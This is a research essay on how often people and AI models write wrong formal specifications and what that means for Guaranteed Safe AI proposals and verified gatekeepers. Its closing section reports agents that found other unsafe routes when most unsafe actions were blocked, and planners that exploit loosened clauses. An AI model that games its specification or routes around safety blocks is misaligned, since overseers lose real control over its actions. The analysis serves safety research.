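Most of the TLA+ failures came from mismatched names. A configuration file tells the model checker which constants and properties to look for, and the AI models were not given this file. Of the three models' failures, 64 percent were well-formed specifications whose names did not match it. One specification of a clock, for example, called its main formula `Spec` where the file expected `HC`. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied the names, Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate rose from 16 to 26 percent. Such mistakes do little harm in practice, because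 the model checker reports them immediately. The difficulty of the problem had a larger effect on the pass rate. Without the names, the three models together passed 25 percent of the basic problems and 2 percent of the harder ones.

Names also affect results in temporal logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got 8 percent of formulas right without examples and 15 percent with five. The scores were low mainly because the model used the wrong names for the basic facts. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the same model got 49 of 112 aerospace requirements right (44 percent). The two papers used different requirements, so names may explain only part of the gap.

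VeriFast needs a contract that states what a function must do, plus many notes about how the function changes the computer's memory. The models were much better at writing the contracts. Fan and colleagues examined 1,652 errors in drafts that failed verification, and found that 94 percent concerned syntax or the notes, while only 6 percent were errors of logic. When the models started from English, 71 percent of their contracts had the intended meaning, 11 percent were stronger, and 17 percent were weaker or otherwise different. Fan and colleagues count the stronger contracts as successes, but a client who asked for less might not, so the error rate is between 17 and 29 percent. The human judges often disagreed about these contracts because the English was ambiguous.

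### Why bad drafts pass

Some drafts pass because they require almost nothing. Of the 30 TLA+ drafts that passed, nine described systems that never left their initial state, and another nine checked only that variables had values of the right type. The other 12 are 4 percent of all 300 drafts. Bisharat and colleagues give a stricter figure of 1.7 percent, which is hard to interpret. They replaced each checked property with "true", ran the check again, and counted the original pass as meaningful only if the new run failed. No system can violate "true", so those failures must have come from another part of the specification that used the property.

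The Frama-C study tested whether a faulty program would mislead the models. Each model received a requirement and a program that did not meet it, and was not told the program was wrong. A specification that matched the requirement should make verification fail. Of the 1,730 specifications that parsed, 185 (11 percent) let the faulty program pass. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the fault, and 111 described what the faulty program did instead of what was required. An engineer who lets a model read the code while it writes the specification risks getting a specification that repeats the code's faults.

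Wang, Chen and colleagues counted 32 percent of GPT-5.5's parsed specifications as faithful, compared with 43 percent for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 45 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 scored lowest mostly because the automatic test could not classify 42 percent of its specifications, which tended to be more complicated. Each model was right about 55 percent of the time on the specifications the test could classify. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, so these figures probably understate what the models can do.

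In the Python study, drafts for single functions were more often too loose than too strict. GPT-5-mini's drafts accepted every valid case on 82 percent of the problems but rejected every invalid case on only 60 percent. In real projects, drafts were more often too strict. A single-function specification failed if it gave even one wrong verdict among roughly 200 test cases. About half of these failures involved the type or range of the inputs, and a description might never mention some of the invalid cases, such as letters in place of numbers.

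### Newer models on textbook theorems

GPT-5.2, working with Lean and search tools, translated textbook theorems into 198 formal statements that compiled. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of them were wrong. An expert also found three errors in a sample of 70 statements that both judges had accepted. These figures suggest that about 30 percent of the 198 statements were unfaithful to the theorems.

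Lean's error messages partly explain why so many statements compiled but were wrong. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them (17%). With Lean's feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76 (37%). The model wrote many more good statements with the feedback, but it also revised many bad ones until they compiled, without correcting what they said.

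GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better in one attempt without tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of their statements, but a closer review by two newer models found real errors in only four of those. That is 0.5 percent of GPT-6 Astra's statements that compiled and 1.4 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's. These rates are minimums, because nobody rechecked the statements GPT-5.2 accepted and Claude Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. If GPT-5.2 missed about one error in ten, as the two judges of the earlier statements seem to have done, the rates would still be 2 percent or less.

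### The AuxSpec review

For *AuxSpec* (2026), Wang, Yuan and colleagues used AI models to turn 3,037 programming exercises into Lean files. Each file specifies which inputs are valid and defines a correct output twice, once in ordinary logic and once as a test that Lean can run. A theorem states that the two definitions agree on every valid input, so that test cases run on one definition also count as evidence about the other.

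DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned the files, Kimi-K3 wrote and repaired them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged them. Every file had to pass its test cases and the AI judge's review. AI agents then tried to prove the theorems, and Lean checked the proofs.

One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared 300 of the files with their English descriptions without help from any model. The review and the proof attempts turned up 14 specification errors, or 4.7 per 100 problems:

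| What exposed the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| The human review only | 9 |
| Both the review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| A proof attempt only | 2 |

In each of the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, an AI agent had already proved the theorem. The proofs were valid, but they showed only that the two definitions agreed with each other, and both definitions contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise.

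AI models wrote all the faulty parts. The published results don't show whether a given mistake began in DeepSeek's plan or in Kimi-K3's text. The only human errors on record are the reviewer's failures to catch two of the faulty parts.

The true error rate is probably somewhat higher. The reviewer found three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed, or 60 percent, which happens to match Panko's average for one person reading a spreadsheet. If the reviewer also found 60 percent of the errors that proofs cannot expose, there were about 15 of those instead of nine, and the overall rate was closer to 7 percent. This estimate is very rough because the 60 percent figure is based on only five errors.

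These files had gone through as many as 18 rounds of repair. On the first attempt at the same 300 problems, 44 percent of Kimi-K3's specifications and 58 percent of Claude Opus 5's met the acceptance criteria. On the VERINA benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rate rose from 42 to 85 percent when the prompt included test cases.

### Do models and people make the same errors?

Many AI errors resemble human ones. One of the two errors that the AuxSpec reviewer missed was a matter of missing brackets, which also spoiled a dozen of the human specifications in CLEVER. The clause was:

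`∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`

`∀ i` means "for every i" and `↔` means "if and only if". A reader naturally takes `i < n → A ↔ B` to mean that, for every position *i* below *n*, A holds exactly when B does. Lean groups it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. At positions past the end of the list, the left side is automatically true, so B must be true there too. The specification therefore rejected every output. The test cases did not reveal this because they ran the other definition.

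Models also make mistakes with conditions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several models reversed the "if … then" in one requirement, much as people who know Z sometimes read "if" as "only if". GPT-4o misread "unless" in an aerospace requirement as a plain "not".

Omissions are common too. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained two small models on their data, and two reviewers examined 100 of the specifications that had passed the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, and each of the ten lacked a restriction on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. (In a similar audit for *SpecGuard* (2026), Biyani and Dvijotham found 52 of 60 AI-written Lean certificates faithful, although Lean had accepted the proofs in all 60.)

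It is less clear whether people and models overlook the same errors. In one textbook theorem, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions, and the formal statement is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of three human reviewers still gave the statement 10 out of 10 for faithfulness. GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

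The fullest comparison covers 69 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected and people had also reviewed. A majority of the human reviewers judged 57 of them unfaithful, and a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol caught 47 of those. The AI review also found two errors, later confirmed in Lean, that the human majority had missed. Since people and models miss some different errors, using both should catch more than either alone. But the comparison can't show how many errors both missed, because it used human judgement as the standard for correctness.

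A different kind of reviewer may catch more errors than a second model would. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 70 of 72 statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted, including three that the expert found wrong. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models that checked AI-written specifications were right 64 percent of the time and raised too many false alarms.

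### What remains of the human rate

A model that writes good Lean or temporal logic removes most of the errors that people make with the notation, which accounted for about 60 percent of the faulty specifications in CLEVER. It can't remove a mistake in what the person asks for. Suppose the person states a requirement wrongly with probability *r*, the model's draft departs from the stated requirement with probability *d*, and the person misses such a departure with probability *m*. If the person corrects every departure they notice but never notices their own wrong requirement, the chance that the final clause is wrong is:

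`r + (1 − r) × d × m`

The table sets *r* at 2 percent, roughly the rate for original spreadsheet formulas. It uses two values for *m*: 40 percent, the average for one person reading a spreadsheet, and 51 percent, the share of wrong AI-written postconditions that programmers accepted.

| Drafts that depart from the requirement | Final errors if the person misses 40% | If the person misses 51% |
|---|---|---|
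| 30% | 13.8% | 17.0% |
| 4.7% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

If the model is poor, most errors in the final specifications come from its drafts. But if it errs on only 1 percent of drafts, at least 80 percent of the final errors come from mistakes in the person's own requirement. Those mistakes would leave 2 percent of specifications wrong even with a perfect model.

The 2 percent is an assumption, and the real figure could be higher. *Beyond Compilation* flags 18 of its 227 textbook statements (8 percent) as either false as written or missing context lost during extraction. Published theorems can also be missing assumptions, as AnnalsChallenge showed. Someone describing a new system has no textbook or journal editor to catch such gaps.

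Deciding which drafts to approve also becomes harder as the drafts improve. The programmers who judged postconditions rejected 49 percent of the wrong ones, but also 26 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, if 30 percent of drafts are wrong, a reader rejects about five wrong drafts for every six correct ones. If only 1 percent are wrong, the reader rejects more than 50 correct drafts for each wrong one. A reader who raises that many false alarms may stop objecting, and would then approve the rare wrong draft too.

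## Do spreadsheet and code error rates carry over to safety specifications?

People get about 2 percent of original spreadsheet formulas wrong even after careful work, and programmers leave around 6 defects per 100 lines of code that compiles but that nobody has checked. Researchers who knew temporal logic got 28 percent of short formulas wrong. Either formal specifications are much harder to write, or these figures measure different things. The studies so far cover classroom formulas, mathematics and small programs, so any estimate for a safety specification depends on how well error rates carry over from those tasks.

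### Reasons to expect similar rates

People who write specifications are often programmers or engineers, and they bring the same habits to the task. Their mistakes also look similar. Writing `belt_speed` instead of `arm_speed` resembles pointing a spreadsheet formula at the wrong row, and omitting `or person_inside` resembles leaving rent out of a forecast.

In both spreadsheets and specifications, errors are very unevenly spread, and people are nearly as confident about wrong work as about right work. These similarities are better evidence than the error rates themselves that spreadsheet findings carry over to specifications. But they concern how errors are distributed and noticed, so they are little help in estimating how many errors a specification contains.

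Panko's claim that similar tasks have similar error rates can't settle whether spreadsheet and code error rates carry over to safety specifications, because he has no measure of difficulty separate from the error rates themselves. A more useful question is what might make a specification clause harder to write correctly than a spreadsheet cell.

### Where a clause differs from a cell

Writing a clause involves several decisions. The robot-arm clause, `always ((gate_open or person_inside) → arm_speed ≤ 250)`, required eight, for four operators, three variables and a number. That is only three more than a spreadsheet formula such as `=B4*C4-D4`, which requires five, for three cell references and two operators.

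A clause also has to be right in every situation, while a spreadsheet formula only has to be right for the numbers people enter. A system described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states and more than a quadrillion possible sequences of five states, and the clause's author will have pictured only a handful of them.

Someone writing a specification has no output to look at and often has no document to check a clause against. Pryor describes a spreadsheet review in which the main question was how to treat capital allowances, a form of tax relief, and nobody would say what the right treatment was. The developer had been told only to copy the method in another spreadsheet, which came from a competitor and had no documentation. Pryor's remedy is a written specification, but someone who is still writing the specification can't use that remedy and has to go back to what the client wants.

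Some differences favour specifications. They can be short, and most of their clauses follow standard patterns, as did 92 percent of the specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected. If writers got only 1 percent of the standard clauses wrong but 28 percent of the others, a specification with 92 standard clauses and eight unusual ones would have 3.2 errors on average, 2.2 of them in the unusual clauses. The 1 percent is a guess, but the example shows how a high error rate on tricky formulas could coexist with an overall rate of a few percent.

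Software can also check a specification for contradictions. Suppose another clause requires the arm to pull back at 400 millimetres per second or faster whenever an alarm sounds. This conflicts with the speed limit if the alarm sounds while the gate is open. The simplest check is whether any run satisfies both clauses. It misses the conflict because in many runs the alarm never sounds while the gate is open. A stronger check is whether the machine can satisfy both clauses whatever the people around it do, and this reveals the conflict.

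Neither check helps with a clause that is too loose. Deleting `or person_inside` only makes the specification easier to satisfy, so it can't create a contradiction.

### Converting formulas into decisions

If a share *f* of formulas is wrong and each contains *m* independent decisions, the error rate per decision is:

`1 − (1 − f)^(1/m)`

If 28 percent of formulas are wrong and each formula involves five decisions, the error rate per decision is 6.4 percent. The table shows how much the result depends on *m*. The last column uses the students' error rate.

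| Decisions per formula | 28% of formulas wrong | 47% of formulas wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 47% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Five decisions is a fair count for the simpler formulas that Greenman and colleagues asked for. `Red until (always (not Red))` has three operators and two mentions of the light. The formula for a light that is on in exactly one state has six operators and three mentions, or nine decisions. An example from the first round, "x1 holds after one or more steps", needs only three. With five decisions in each formula, sampling error means the researchers' error rate could be anywhere from 4 to 10 percent per decision.

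The temporal logic error rate of 6 percent per decision can't be compared directly with Panko's usual range of 1 to 5 errors per 100 actions, because only the temporal logic rate has been converted to decisions. If a spreadsheet formula also takes five decisions, an error rate of 2 percent per formula is 0.4 percent per decision. The rate for temporal logic is then about 15 times as high, whether we count per formula or per decision.

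Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Greenman and colleagues deliberately asked tricky questions, while the 2 percent figure is for spreadsheets after careful development. Undergraduates who built the harder income forecast made errors in 5.6 percent of cells, which lowers the ratio to five, although many of those cells held no formula.

Error rates also differ widely between decisions, which an average per decision doesn't show. People often leave out "always", but hardly anyone would write "Blue" for "Red". If "always" goes wrong in 15 percent of formulas, an error rate of about 4 percent in each of the other four decisions brings the total to 28 percent. A specification with few tricky temporal operators should therefore have a much lower error rate than the classroom formulas, even if its clauses are long.

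### Database queries

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, may be a closer comparison to formal specification than spreadsheets are. In both SQL and formal specification, the writer turns an English sentence into a short expression in an exact notation. A SQL query describes the rows someone wants, and the software works out how to find them. Queries might have a lower error rate than specifications because they return an answer that the writer can inspect.

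Error rates in published collections are high. BIRD is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems turn English questions into SQL, using reference queries written by human annotators. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of BIRD's development set, in which each example went through individual annotation, cross-review and a final inspection. The reviewers corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples, about 27 percent. In the largest group of corrected examples, only the SQL needed correcting, and the most common fault was a query whose logic did not match the question.

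*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors in more than half of 498 examples that the BIRD team had carefully chosen from the same set, and in more than 60 percent of the 121 public reference queries of another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. The two audits of BIRD overlap, so much of the gap between 27 percent and more than half probably comes from how strict the auditors were. Some of the errors were in the English question rather than the SQL.

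These queries are longer than the temporal-logic formulas. If a typical query takes 15 decisions, an error rate of 27 percent per query works out to about 2 percent per decision, and 50 percent per query to 4.5 percent. Both are below the 6.4 percent for temporal logic, as one would expect if seeing the answer helps.

*Learning SQL from within* (2024) cites a large study in which 54 percent of students' attempts at SQL queries contained syntax errors, which the database rejects at once. The paper also distinguishes semantic errors, which a reader can recognise without knowing the task, from logical errors, which only someone who knows the query's purpose can see. Logical errors were among the most persistent, and students often repeated them after several attempts at correction.

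More training may also shift the mix of errors from syntax toward logic. In *SQLRepair* (2021), 36.4 percent of the faulty queries by second-course computer science students had syntax errors, compared with 20.6 percent of those by software engineering students. The rest ran but had faulty logic, such as a test on the wrong column.

### Firewalls and access policies

A firewall's rule set is even closer to a safety specification, because it states which traffic must not pass and a machine applies it to all arriving traffic. Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, examined 84 rule sets that companies were using between 2003 and 2005. He did not know what each company intended, so he looked for 36 kinds of error, judged by well-established practice. For example, he counted an error if web traffic from outside could reach more than 256 addresses, since few companies have that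 many web servers.

| | Check Point firewalls | Cisco PIX firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 54 | 30 |
| Median size | 79 rules and 572 named network objects | 365 lines |
| Median kinds of error, out of 36 | 14 | 6 |

Some of the errors were glaring. More than 60 percent of the firewalls had a rule that let some machines send any kind of traffic anywhere, and 42 percent let in Microsoft file-sharing traffic, a common route for worms. Wool warns that his sample may be biased towards complex and badly configured firewalls, because it came from organisations willing to buy firewall-auditing software. But his count also misses errors where a rule followed good practice yet contradicted the company's own policy.

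Dividing the median error count by the median configuration size gives about 18 kinds of error per 100 rules for Check Point, or 2 per 100 rules and objects combined. For Cisco, it gives 1.6 per 100 lines. Firewalls can therefore support a high or a low estimate, depending on what counts as an element. Wool also counted each kind of error once, however many rules caused it, so these rates don't measure the share of rules that are faulty.

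He found that errors increased with complexity, roughly as:

`kinds of error = 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10`

For a Cisco firewall, complexity is the number of lines minus 50. For Check Point, it is the number of rules multiplied by the number of network connections, plus the number of objects. The formula gives six kinds of error at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. There are only 36 kinds to count, so the total has to level off even if the number of wrong rules keeps growing in proportion to size. The figures therefore don't show that errors grow much more slowly than size.

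Cisco firewalls had about five fewer kinds of error than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity, although Wool considers Cisco's harder to learn and use. He suggests that this difficulty led administrators to keep their rule sets small. The advantage disappeared in large rule sets, but only five of the Cisco rule sets were large. Newer software versions made no difference for either maker.

Rule order is another source of error in firewalls, one that many specifications avoid. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) explain in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* that administrators have to order rules correctly as well as write them correctly, so they must check each new rule against the others. If all the clauses of a specification must hold at once, their order doesn't matter. The problem returns if the author gives some clauses priority over others.

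The combined effect of several rules is hard to see in access policies, which state who may use what. A person's permissions depend on their own settings and those of every group they belong to. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on writing such policies, describes interfaces that hide some of this information in separate windows, and an alternative that puts all of it in one grid. In the experiment by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, people who only read the formal policies picked a wrong one more than half the time.

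People sometimes change a policy for reasons other than correcting an error. In *Policy by Example* (2017), eight people each specified five policies for sharing their own files, then reviewed their decisions three months later. The researchers asked them to label each change as a corrected error, a change of mind or an inability to decide. The distinction matters for safety specifications too, because a clause that was right when its author wrote it can be wrong by the time a machine applies it.

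Errors can persist in formal descriptions that many people rely on. Ghidra, a widely used tool for analysing compiled programs, depends on formal descriptions of what each processor instruction does. In *InSPECtor*, Chesser, Quirk and colleagues (2026) ran instructions on an emulator based on these descriptions and compared the results with those from real hardware. Across five processor families, they found more than 38,920 discrepancies, which they traced to 125 separate bugs. They give no error rate per rule. They found so many errors because they could check the descriptions against physical processors, a kind of reference that safety specifications lack.

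### A safety specification of 100 clauses

The evidence supports a range of error rates, so the table below uses three. The low rate, 2 percent per clause, is the rate for original spreadsheet formulas after careful development. The middle rate, 6 percent, comes from code that compiles but nobody has checked. The high rate, 20 percent, is the lower end of the range for short, tricky formulas in temporal logic, and is close to the 22 percent that AI audits found in the expert-reviewed AnnalsChallenge.

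The "clustered" column assumes that specifications differ from one another as much as the 25 Dartmouth spreadsheets did (*k* = 0.4). In the check, one independent reader finds 60 percent of the errors, and the author then corrects them without adding new ones.

| Error rate per clause | Expected errors | No errors, independent | No errors, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 13% | 49% |
| 2%, after one check | 0.8 | 45% | 64% |
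| 6% | 6 | 0.2% | 33% |
| 6%, after one check | 2.4 | 9% | 46% |
| 20% | 20 | Practically zero | 21% |
| 20%, after one check | 8 | 0.02% | 30% |

The true values are probably between those in the last two columns. The clustered figures for the high rate are slightly too high because that distribution allows more than 100 errors in 100 clauses. A distribution that doesn't allow this gives 18 percent instead of 21 before the check.

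Clustering makes an error-free specification more likely, but it also raises the average number of errors in specifications that have any. Before any check, a specification with clustered errors has, if it has any, about four errors on average at the low rate, nine at the middle rate and 25 at the high rate.

For a first draft that only a syntax checker has seen, the middle rate seems the best guess. An experienced author who mostly uses standard patterns and tests the clauses on example runs might reach the low rate. The high rate fits a specification with many unusual temporal conditions. One independent check helps at every rate, but even at the low rate it leaves at least a one-in-three chance that the specification contains an error. The check probably helps less than the table suggests, because reviewers are more likely to miss omissions than other errors and share some of the author's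 misconceptions.

### Proposals that rest on formal specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of work among its priorities.

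The proposal ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 3 is a hand-written specification of a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Level 6 is also hand-written but comprehensive, and level 7 covers everything that people might want in every context. The 100-clause example is probably between levels 3 and 6.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Specifying this would require a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of the consequences of advice. But they point out that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, and they list narrower tasks that could be useful soon, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

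Error rates support that distinction. Such a specification with five clauses has a 90 percent chance of being entirely correct at the low error rate and a 73 percent chance at the middle rate, assuming errors in different clauses are independent. One check raises these chances to 96 and 89 percent.

Critics doubt that the approach will go much further than such cases. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but thinks many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about the safety problem in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people worked out directly what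 could go wrong.

The world model can be wrong as well. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a system can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if its model of the world is of the wrong kind. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this type of worry by calculating that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a verified system should stay within its specification for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an ε of 0.01 percent and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent.

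As with clauses, the chance that both the model and the specification hold up is the product of their separate chances. At the low error rate, with one check and independent errors, the specification has a 45 percent chance of being free of errors. The chance that both hold up is then about 41 percent, and most of the risk comes from the specification.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification doesn't have to capture all human preferences, because it can mark out conditions that the system must avoid. The essay considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots. It adds that a simple backup controller can take over before the main one reaches unsafe conditions, so the specification only has to cover the conditions from which the backup can recover. This is a good answer to the concern about error rates, because it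 reduces the number of clauses and makes each one easier to write.

The essay also says that an explicit specification lets many people audit it. That helps only if auditors can see the errors, and Siu and colleagues' participants correctly judged whether a specification guaranteed a win only 45 percent of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more promising suggestion, that AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. People in the access-policy experiment did better when they judged examples than when they only read the policies.

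Both texts add that other approaches to AI safety have the same gap between what people intend and what they specify. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes another formal objective, but it is less convincing against Hatfield-Dodds, who wants to spend the effort on something other than specifications. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible".

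The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In an interview, ARIA (2025) described a shift towards a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification.

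The programme's director, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One branch of the programme therefore develops tools that help people write and audit specifications, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

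*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of AI agents, also calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of AI translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though recent models have done far better on textbook theorems in Lean. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest of four grades of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies.

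*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026) proves that any finite set of rules for approving programs will fail to approve some safe ones. This limits how useful a gatekeeper can be, but it doesn't cause the opposite failure, in which the gatekeeper approves a dangerous program.

### When a system optimises against the text

Many spreadsheet errors do little harm. Only 16 percent of the errors in the second Dartmouth audit changed a result by 10 percent or more. If the same share of clause errors were serious, 100 clauses at the low error rate would have a 72 percent chance of containing no serious error.

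The share of spreadsheet errors that cause harm depends partly on chance, because an error stays harmless if the values that expose it happen not to occur. Chance no longer plays the same role when a system searches for the best plan. Suppose a faulty clause in a specification wrongly permits one plan in 1,000. A person who picks a permitted plan at random will probably never notice the fault, but a planner that compares 10,000 plans will find about ten bad ones and choose one of them if it scores highest.

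Only some specification errors help a planner score better. If the robot-arm clause has "and" in place of "or", a planner that tries to finish as many parts as possible will run the arm at full speed near a person whenever the gate is closed. A clause that wrongly allowed the arm to stop in an awkward position would not help the planner finish more parts, so it might never exploit the error. Errors that make a clause too strict reduce output but seldom reduce safety, unless the clause forbids something that safety requires, such as pulling back when the alarm sounds.

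Some evidence suggests that systems do find these gaps. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. Even with 94 percent of their unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, one of the faulty rewards in the traffic simulation caused harm only once the agents became more capable.

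Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people or machines aim at it, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system optimises strongly. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This removes the pressure that comes from the specification itself, but not the pressure from the system's other goals, such as producing more parts.

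The spreadsheet share is therefore a poor guide here. A better starting point is the share of errors that loosen a clause in a way the system could exploit. If half of errors did this, the chance that 100 clauses contain no such error would be 37 percent at the low rate, compared with the 72 percent that the spreadsheet share implies. Nobody has measured this share for safety specifications, and it would change with the system's goal and its ability to search.

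Conservative limits can make some errors harmless. If the safe speed for the arm is 250 millimetres per second and the author intends to write 200, a small mistake in the number does no damage. But the margin doesn't help if the author forgot that a person might be inside with the gate closed, because the limit then never applies.
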